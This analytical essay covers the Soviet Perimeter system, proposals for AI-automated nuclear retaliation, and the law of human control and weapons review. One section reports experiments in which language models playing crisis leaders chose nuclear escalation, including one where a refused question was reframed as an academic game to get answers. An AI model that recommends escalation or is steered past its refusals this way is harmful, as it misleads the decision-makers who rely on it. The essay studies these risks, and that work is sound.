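The most careful reconstruction is Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the political and military leaders would confer over a secure line and could send a *preliminary command*, which opened the channels that a launch order would need. Because this command did not itself order a launch, the threshold for sending it was not especially high. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond.

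The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself once it had confirmed that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes a similar account from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. In that account, "higher authority" gave permission in advance, and duty officers hurried to deep bunkers shaped like concrete globes. If there was seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and all communications had failed, the officers could launch the command rockets. These were modified SS-17 missiles that would transmit the launch order to nuclear missiles in their silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

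The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) gives the machine a larger role. In this account, a high official switched Perimeter on in a crisis, and it then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If it detected a nuclear explosion and the line to the General Staff was dead, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

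In all these accounts a person remained in the chain, but it is unclear how much that person decided. Podvig regards the operators' autonomy as unknown. He adds that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, which they would have activated during high tension after notifying the adversary. Soviet documents, which are better evidence than the nickname, show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this way. Still, an officer in a bunker, with prior permission to launch and nobody left to call, may have had little room for judgement.

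Contrary to the popular idea of Perimeter, Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources said that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. The secrecy around the system fits this explanation, because a threat cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. When Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Yarynich told Thompson of a further advantage, which a lawyer would see as the system's main problem: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

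Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Its present condition is uncertain. ABC News reported in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has since described it as improved and functioning, but Warrior Maven points out that he did not make clear what he meant by either word. Podvig cautions that Russian procedures today may differ from Soviet ones. None of these accounts mentions machine learning.

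### The case for an American equivalent

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new weapons are reducing the time a president would have to decide on a response. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive within six minutes of launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected and destroy the communications a president would need. An adversary that believed it could prevent the United States from retaliating would see less risk in striking first. They propose that the president decide in advance which response should follow which attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved options and direct the response.

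Lowther and McGiffin weigh this against three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence suggested an attack was coming. It could also place its missiles close to its adversaries, hoping that shared danger would lead to arms control, but this would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

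Comparing the machine with what a president could do in six minutes makes their case stronger. A plan that advisers and lawyers had worked on for several months, with casualty estimates in front of them, could well be more considered than a choice made in panic. Lowther and McGiffin do not make this last point, and they are more tentative than their title suggests. They concede that AI's failures are "numerous" and that it cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learned the game of Go.

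Assured retaliation does not depend on speed if submarines survive. A government that fears losing its leader can also delegate authority to other people, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. These options do not fully resolve the worry about communications, but there is a good case for tougher radio links and more survivable forces.

Perimeter's reserve post had to wait for nuclear explosions, whereas the American system proposed by Lowther and McGiffin would respond to its own assessment of an incoming attack. In the test scenario, where five missiles appear on a screen and nothing explodes, the American system might have launched even though Perimeter's conditions would not have been met.

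AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that manipulated inputs and missing training data, which weaken AI in early warning, also count against letting AI make launch decisions. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it selective data that tended to confirm existing fears. The resulting bias contributed to a war scare in 1983. Many people who favour AI in early warning therefore oppose giving it the launch decision. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout NC3 but that "pressing the button must stay with the president".

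### Whether automation makes threats more effective

A state might also automate a launch to make an aggressive threat believable. If carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, the other side may assume that no leader would do it, but fear of retaliation would not stop a computer. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to a game of chicken, which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

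Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the idea on the British public and members of parliament in *Out of the Loop*. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries. Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's intervention.

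| Sample | Perceived chance of a Russian launch | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference: 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without | About 9 points lower with automation |

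Each member of the public read one explicit threat, while the MPs read both in random order. The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two left this out, which made them a harder test. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the effect on the public was more than 13 points. That figure probably comes from the second survey, since they describe a sample of over 1,000.

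Automation made MPs more willing to back down, even though it did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive backing down to a machine. The study did not test either explanation.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and that in the automated version the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this without exposing its software, and would have good reason to bluff. The experiment therefore somewhat supports the fear that automation could help an aggressor, but it does not show that a dead hand would better deter a nuclear first strike, which is what Lowther and McGiffin want it for.

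### When the leader decides

In a fully automatic system, the duty to take precautions must fall on the leader who approves the conditions and switches the system on. In a sense, the leader also continues to decide for as long as he or she can switch it off. That ability matters because Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive, and nobody can do so after the leader dies.

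Perimeter divided the launch decision between a leader, who could give permission without being sure that an attack was real, and an officer, who could launch later without knowing much about the targets or the state of the war. Each might sincerely think that the other was responsible. It seems better to treat both as having decided to launch, since neither could have caused the launch alone.

Naval mines are an older example of a weapon whose user sets the trigger in advance. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. With Perimeter, by contrast, the leaders' loss of control was one of the conditions for launching. The convention covers only mines at sea, so the comparison is only an analogy, but states once agreed that a weapon with a preset trigger should stop working when nobody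 is in charge of it.

Planners could judge distinction in advance for fixed targets, since a missile silo's function does not change from week to week. Proportionality depends much more on timing. Destroying a silo brings a large military advantage if there is a missile inside but very little if the missile has gone, and many silos might be empty by the time Perimeter's conditions were met. Fallout depends on the wind, and refugees may have moved close to a base. Decision-makers can consider some of these facts if they approve a launch during a crisis, but not if they approve it years earlier. An early approval would therefore need at least an expiry date and regular review.

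A judgement made in advance is sound only if the strike would be lawful in every situation that could trigger it. A few strikes on remote military targets might meet this condition, but a prearranged attack on silos near a large town probably would not.

### Self-defence without a government

In one respect, Perimeter is easier to justify than launch under attack. Nuclear explosions on a state's territory are strong evidence of an armed attack, and false missile tracks cannot produce them.

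The sensors Thompson describes can detect an explosion but not who caused it. Under *Oil Platforms*, a state must prove who attacked it, but a system with its missiles aimed at the United States would fire them there no matter who had sent the weapon. The system also could not tell an accident from a deliberate strike. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have decided not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. An automatic rule removes that discretion unless its designers write it into the launch conditions.

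Necessity is even harder to show. A state that has lost its government may face further attacks, so a strike on the enemy's remaining launchers could have a defensive purpose, but a strike on cities would do little to stop those launchers. Supporters of a dead hand would answer that its value lies in preventing the first attack, and the International Court of Justice declined in 1996 to rule on the policy of deterrence. But if the system fires, deterrence has already failed, so a court would have to judge the launch by what it could still achieve.

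The loss of a whole government is perhaps the clearest case of the "extreme circumstance" that the Court left undecided. But the Court held that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. Automating the Russian threat in the survey might make it more effective, but the threat would still clearly be unlawful under this rule, because NATO would be lawfully helping Estonia to defend itself.

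### Retaliation as reprisal

If a retaliatory strike broke humanitarian law, a government might defend it as a *belligerent reprisal*, a normally unlawful act that the law may permit to make an enemy stop its own serious violations, but not for revenge. Under the usual conditions, the enemy must have committed a serious violation first, and the reprisal must be a last resort, be proportionate to that violation, and end once the enemy complies with the law. The government must also give a warning where feasible and make the decision at the highest level.

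States and courts disagree on whether a reprisal may ever target civilians. Additional Protocol I forbids it. In 2000, trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Kupreškić* case that customary law does too, so that the ban would also cover states outside the treaty. They relied heavily on the demands of humanity and public conscience. Britain's military manual rejects that reasoning as unconvincing and at odds with what states do. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2005 study of customary law, found a trend towards a ban but too much contrary practice to declare one. The International Court of Justice avoided the issue in 1996 and said only that any right of reprisal would be subject to proportionality.

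| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Not a party to the Protocol; maintains that its limits on reprisals remove a deterrent that protects civilians |
| Britain | Party, but reserves a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government |
| France | Party, but reserves the means it considers indispensable to protect its civilians from grave violations, which many lawyers read as keeping reprisals available |
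| Russia, China, North Korea | Parties with no reservation on reprisals |
| India | Not a party; told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that a nuclear reprisal would be unlawful even after a nuclear attack |
| Pakistan, Israel | Not parties, so the treaty ban does not bind them |

The treaty ban may not restrict even Russia's and China's use of nuclear weapons, if Britain and France are right that it does not cover such weapons. India's position has also become hard to reconcile with its policy of "massive" retaliation against a nuclear attack, which it adopted after its 1998 nuclear tests.

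Opponents of reprisals against civilians argue that they punish people for their government's crimes and invite further reprisals. Supporters of keeping them available argue that a state with no lawful way to answer atrocities may be less able to deter them. The deterrence argument has some force in a long conventional war, where the enemy can receive a warning and change its conduct, but it is much weaker in a nuclear exchange that may be over within an hour.

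An automatic launch would struggle to meet even the permissive version of the rules. Sensors can detect an explosion but cannot determine whether the attack was unlawful, and the enemy may have aimed at a missile base, which could be a lawful target. The Soviet idea of telling the adversary that the automatic mode was on would have provided a warning of sorts. But once the launch conditions were met, nobody could have checked whether the enemy was ready to stop, or called off the response if it was. Britain's reservation seems to rule out automatic launch for Britain, because it requires a decision at the highest level after the enemy has ignored the warning.

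### A fixed rule and a learned model

The accounts by Hoffman and Podvig reduce Perimeter's rule to four conditions:

launch only if *P* and *E* and *S* and *O*,

where *P* is prior permission, *E* is evidence of nuclear explosions, *S* is silence from the leadership and the General Staff, and *O* is the duty officer's decision. Engineers can look for harmless events that would satisfy these conditions. A severe earthquake, for example, could shake the seismic sensors and cut the telephone lines at once, which is a reason to require radiation readings as well. Lawyers can ask whether a launch would be justified in each case that the engineers find.

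A learned model might instead launch when a score calculated from thousands of inputs passes a threshold. The leader would be approving that threshold and a set of test results, but nobody could list all the combinations of inputs that would lead to a launch. Nobody could therefore check that the strike would be lawful in every case. Schwartz and Horowitz draw a related contrast between Dead Hand's hard-coded rules and opaque machine learning, whose decisions people may not understand.

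Investigators could trace either system to the person who activated it, and either launch would be the state's act. The cases differ in what that person could have foreseen. A leader who activated Perimeter knew that explosions followed by silence could lead to a launch. A leader who activated a learned model might truthfully say that nobody had expected sunlight on a certain kind of cloud to set it off, so criminal intent would be harder to prove. But that leader knew the model might have undiscovered triggers, which is a good reason to call the activation reckless.

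Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Asteroids a kilometre wide hit the Earth roughly once every half a million years. Engineers would have to run a model for about 1.5 million years without a false launch to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that false launches are rarer than that. For a fixed rule, they can at least argue from the design by showing which components would have to fail together, but they have no comparable way to reason about a large learned model.

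Designers could limit the problem by allowing the model only to block a launch. A launch would still require the fixed conditions and the officer's consent, but the model could block it if, say, the pattern of explosions looked like an accident. An unforeseen error in the model could then prevent retaliation but not start a war. Supporters of a dead hand would dislike this, because an enemy that learned how to trigger the block could disable the deterrent.

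## Experiments with AI advice in simulated nuclear crises

A government that would never let software launch a missile may still use it to advise the people who can. Some researchers put language models into simulated crises and record the actions the models select. Others give people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and count how often people follow it. None of these experiments tested a fielded nuclear system, and none of the human participants was deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, so applying the results to a president requires inference.

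### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a preprint from King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from thirty actions, described in words without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident or a misunderstood order, and only the affected side knew.

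At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

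Each model appeared only fourteen times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so a single appearance accounts for about seven percentage points. The last column covers three cases. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Time pressure appears to explain this, but Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

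Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that such experiments have produced alarming headlines. The 95% figure is easy to misread because the models were playing leaders in a contest with a winner and a loser, rather than advising them. No people played the same games, so the results also cannot show whether the models were more willing than human players to use nuclear weapons.

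### Later tests and earlier ones

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Payne's games, but two studies from August 2026 bear on the same question. The larger is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which supplies AI tools for American defence work.

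In one study, researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the country's survival. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

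The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

These results contradict Payne's less than they seem to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games lasted about sixteen turns on average, with two players choosing each time, which makes about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

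1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%.

Counting by game therefore explains much of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the choice of models and the design of the games, in which each side could provoke the other and often faced a deadline.

The benchmark's findings on consistency may matter more to a lawyer than either figure. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, some runs recommended a nuclear threat or strike and others did not. An officer who asks once will see one recommendation with a plausible rationale, and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

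On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the countries' real nuclear doctrines differ. They collected no answers from human experts, so their benchmark can only compare models with one another.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a scripted contest between two fictional countries. The models advised the only country with nuclear weapons, and its opponent could not retaliate. Touchent presented the contest as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

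In one version of the scenario, the model's side was going to win whether or not it launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the figure to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in 37%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of language.

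The launch rates are poor evidence of how a model would advise a government. Launching guaranteed victory, the prompt did not mention civilians, and each version was run only thirty times. The difference in rates between versions, which described the same crisis and differed only in language, is more informative.

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel described an experiment in which AI models ran eight simulated nations in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models tested escalated to some degree, even from the peaceful start. The models rarely used nuclear weapons.

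Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The later studies lack this comparison with people. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues wrote more cautiously, in a sentence Touchent quotes, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. The models in both 2024 experiments are now several generations old.

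### How people respond to machine advice

A model's reckless recommendation does harm only if somebody follows it. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people follow AI advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They published the results in 2024.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the source as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct. Automation bias followed a pattern similar to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a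 subject are the most overconfident.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 9% of trials.

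The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the public. They did so in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in decision aids was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be one reason.

The cadets may instead have resisted the advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys. And the cadets were students answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, not officers in a crisis.

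Research on serving officers and officials is scarce. The British MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, described in the section on Perimeter, judged a threat from an automated system but received no advice from one.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for nuclear warning because a government would presumably adopt only a model that seemed very accurate.

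People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight 655 as an example and write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian. The official investigation only partly supports this account, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types and the crew mostly overlooked the data it did show. Still, an AI adviser is useless if nobody consults it, and a blanket rule that officers should distrust software could lead to deaths.

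### How advice can shape a human decision

A president can give the final order after software has already made many of the choices that led to it, including which evidence to put in the briefing. Even if every report in a briefing is accurate, the briefing can mislead if it omits that a working radar detected nothing.

Software may also decide which options the president sees. In the main test by Jensen and colleagues, a model could not recommend consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information, because these were not among the options it was given. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Unlike the models, a president could add to a prepared list, but may not think to do so in the few minutes available. The order of the list could matter too, for example if waiting for confirmation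 appears last, after several kinds of strike.

Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang warn in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that poorly designed planning software could give too little weight to escalation and so recommend a conventional strike that damages the enemy's nuclear command system. A leader who approved the strike would do so without knowing how the enemy was likely to interpret it.

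A stated level of confidence can itself be persuasive. The cadets at West Point gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, although in the experiment the testing had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. This was sensible, because in real life a good test record is a reason for trust. But it means that whoever describes a system's reliability to a president has some influence over the decision.

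These problems are harder to correct when time is short, because a leader may have time to read a recommendation but not to check it. Payne's games suggest that a deadline may also make the recommendation more aggressive. Nobody has tested the two effects together.

On 11 September 2026, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan told an audience in Washington that the most advanced models worsen automation bias and add a risk he called "epistemic capture", which he described as more insidious and potentially more dangerous (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). He thinks AI may endanger nuclear operations most by "shaping what commanders believe to be true", without ever having authority over a weapon.

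The phrase "epistemic capture" suggests that a person depends on a machine for the facts needed to judge its advice. On this reading, the person never sees contrary evidence, or sees only the machine's account of it, whereas in automation bias the evidence is available but the person gives it too little weight.

The aircraft experiments do not measure this second problem. In some of the harder rounds, the picture hid a feature that participants needed to check the advice, so Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of errors. A president who receives one combined warning is in much the same position as those participants. Shanahan's warning therefore rests on his experience and judgement rather than an experiment.

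In *Computer says, "war"?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry that people may take such advice for reasoned and even ethical judgement because language models write fluently. Leaders might then feel "off the moral hook" because they imagine that the system shares responsibility for a decision to go to war, although the law does not recognise any such sharing.

### What makes approval a decision

Attribution does not depend on what the president knew, but other legal questions do. Ignorance strengthens the president's defence to a criminal charge but weakens the state's claim that its mistake was reasonable.

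Meaningful human control is the best-known attempt to define what a genuine decision requires. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, in the debate over autonomous weapons. Most versions require the human decision-maker to have the time, information and power to judge, as well as some understanding of how the system works.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) derives a similar list from humanitarian law. A person who must verify a target and weigh the harm to civilians needs training, information, time and procedures that make judgement possible. Human Rights Watch campaigns for strict limits on military AI, and its briefing is about choosing targets in conventional war. But the argument applies to any weapon, because a duty to assess something means little if the person responsible cannot do it.

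The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven added two conditions for the design of the whole system in 2018. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. These conditions cover decisions that engineers and commanders make years before a crisis, when they still have time to think.

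In its comments on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia opposed including the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. But it also called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Russia raised the same objection to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

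Russia is right that no treaty defines meaningful human control, and a vague standard lets every government claim to have met it. But humanitarian law already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which no treaty defines precisely either. States and courts have given them meaning by applying them to cases. The lack of a definition is therefore a reason to write one, and only a weak reason to drop the idea. Russia also does not explain how much the responsible human has to know, which is the main difficulty.

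Another objection is that insisting on human judgement may lead to worse decisions. Software could estimate deaths from fallout using that day's wind, flag months-old intelligence on a silo, or find a target that would serve the same military purpose with fewer people nearby. A president could not work any of this out in a one-minute briefing. If better tools raise the legal standard, as Roscini suggests, a state with a reliable tool might be obliged to use it.

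Human Rights Watch replies that statistical output cannot replace the qualitative judgements the law requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. This is a good argument against software that classifies a strike as lawful, but not against software that gives a person a casualty estimate and its margin of error to weigh. Decision support is most likely to improve compliance when it adds facts the decision-maker would otherwise lack and leaves the legal conclusion open.

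According to the same briefing, a state cannot adopt fast AI-enabled methods and then use the time pressure they create to excuse its failure to take precautions. This argument only partly fits a missile warning, because the flight time of an adversary's missiles would limit the time to decide. Yet a state that plans to launch before those missiles land has chosen their arrival as its deadline. If planners used the minutes that AI saved to launch earlier, it would be hard to argue that the technology had improved human control.

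### The president in the test scenario

The president in the test scenario meets only some of these requirements.

| Element | What it requires | The president's position |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The separate satellite and radar findings, and the fact that a model combined them | Apparently one combined report, with high confidence |
| Understanding | Some idea of what the confidence score means and where nobody has tested the model | Doubtful without prior training |
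| Time | Enough to question the warning as well as choose a response | A few minutes for both |
| Alternatives | A clear option to wait for confirmation | Uncertain, as it depends on what the advisers present |
| Power | Authority to refuse or delay | Complete until the missiles leave |

The president had real control over the response, because nobody could force a launch and the president could choose a remote target instead of a city. The president had much less control over the factual premise for retaliating. When the president decided to retaliate, the only assessment that an attack was under way came from the model, and neither the president nor the officers could test it.

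This counts as human control if the standard requires only that an authorised person give the order and bear responsibility for it. Under Human Rights Watch's view, it probably does not, because the president was in effect applying the law to an account of events that could not be checked.

Klare and Liang propose keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry the result from one to the other. In the test scenario, however, the officers already pass on the report themselves, so this safeguard would help only if the officers could also check the individual sensors and object.

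### Records that would show who decided

Afterwards, the government would say that a human had made the decision, and investigators would need evidence of how. Five kinds of record would be the most useful:

- a timed log of what each sensor reported and what appeared on the officers' screens;
- the version of the model, its inputs, its output and its confidence score, along with any repeated runs that gave a different answer;
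- the options that the software generated, those that it or the staff removed, and the order in which the president received them;
- a recording of the president's conference, which would show whether anyone asked how reliable the warning was and whether anyone could answer;
- the model's test reports and the results of exercises, with the names of those who had read them.

Exercise results are easy to misinterpret. If a model gives the right answer in 990 of 1,000 exercises, an officer who accepts everything it reports will also be right 990 times and will seem to have excellent judgement. Only the ten exercises in which the model was wrong can show whether the officer was using their own judgement.

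Ten cases are also too few, because an officer who caught all ten errors might still miss up to about a quarter of such errors in the long run, at 95% confidence. Trainers would have to insert many more wrong answers, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their experiment, and record how often officers noticed them. Presidents seldom take part in launch exercises, so there may be no such record for them, even though their decisions matter most.

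## The legal review of AI used by United States Strategic Command

Exercises can show how often officers notice a model's errors, but by then someone has usually decided that the model is fit for use. United States Strategic Command, whose head has called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission, must already have made that decision about some of its tools. A legal review is a state's check that a weapon or method of warfare would be lawful to use, made before the state adopts it. It is unclear whether software that only informs or advises people needs such a review.

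### Article 36 and the states it binds

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can reject a weapon outright or approve it with restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how this applies to AI. The duty begins in peacetime, as soon as a state studies the technology, and the review should become more thorough as the project advances. A state that buys a system must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another government's findings.

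The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including five of the nine nuclear-armed states, but fewer than twenty countries are known to review new weapons. Britain and France could argue that their declarations on nuclear weapons exclude nuclear systems from Article 36, although a warning model is not itself a nuclear weapon. The United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

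Buchan also bases a duty of review on the Geneva Conventions, which bind the United States and require every party to ensure respect for humanitarian law. In his view, a state cannot meet that obligation without reviewing new weapons, means and methods of warfare before it fields them. But this duty is narrower than Article 36 because it covers only humanitarian law. The main legal danger of a false warning is a strike against a country that has not attacked, which the UN Charter governs. Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that binds the state, so its wording implies that a review should include the Charter. Buchan's examples, however, come from humanitarian, human rights and environmental law.

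### Whether a warning model is a weapon, means or method

The Protocol does not define the three terms. Lawyers generally understand a weapon as an instrument for committing acts of violence against an adversary, and many states include the sensors and software that form an integral part of it. Buchan's example is Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, which identifies incoming projectiles, determines whether to intercept them and guides the interceptor in one continuous process. A warning model whose output goes to an officer is not part of such a process.

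A *means* of warfare is non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan includes Gospel, an Israeli system that combines data to suggest buildings and other structures as targets, even though people make the final decision. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. A model that proposes targets for a nuclear war plan closely resembles Gospel and would probably need a review.

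The warning model is a harder case because it detects attacks but does not choose targets for retaliation, so one could argue that it affects offensive capability no more than any other source of intelligence does. But under a policy of launch under attack, a warning can determine whether land-based missiles leave their silos before incoming warheads destroy them, which directly affects what the force can do.

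The policy might also be a *method* of warfare, which Buchan describes as the structural way a force uses a weapon, such as attacking with swarms of drones. If a state plans to fire nuclear missiles based on a model's warning, reviewers could examine that plan without deciding whether the model is a means of warfare. This is an inference from Buchan's definitions, since he does not discuss nuclear warning.

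### The American rules

The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, as Buchan quotes it, requires a legal review when the department acquires "weapons or weapon systems". The requirement leaves out means and methods of warfare, so whether a tool needs a review depends on the definition of a weapon system. A 1979 Army regulation limited the term to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. The Army reissued the regulation in 2019 and still defines a weapon by its intended effect. The other services have their own instructions, but a warning model would fall outside any definition of this kind because it does not itself injure anyone or damage anything.

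Whether a model needs a review therefore depends on where it is installed. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is looking for AI that can identify threats in missile defence. A model that directed an interceptor would arguably be part of a weapon system. No American weapons-review rule would clearly cover a similar model that reported missiles to a warning centre, although its errors could have far worse consequences.

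Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar distinction in a memorandum on counter-drone equipment that he signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, but that equipment such as passive sensors will not face extensive review. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy. The memorandum does not govern nuclear warning, but it suggests that the department sees less need for lawyers to examine sensors than weapons.

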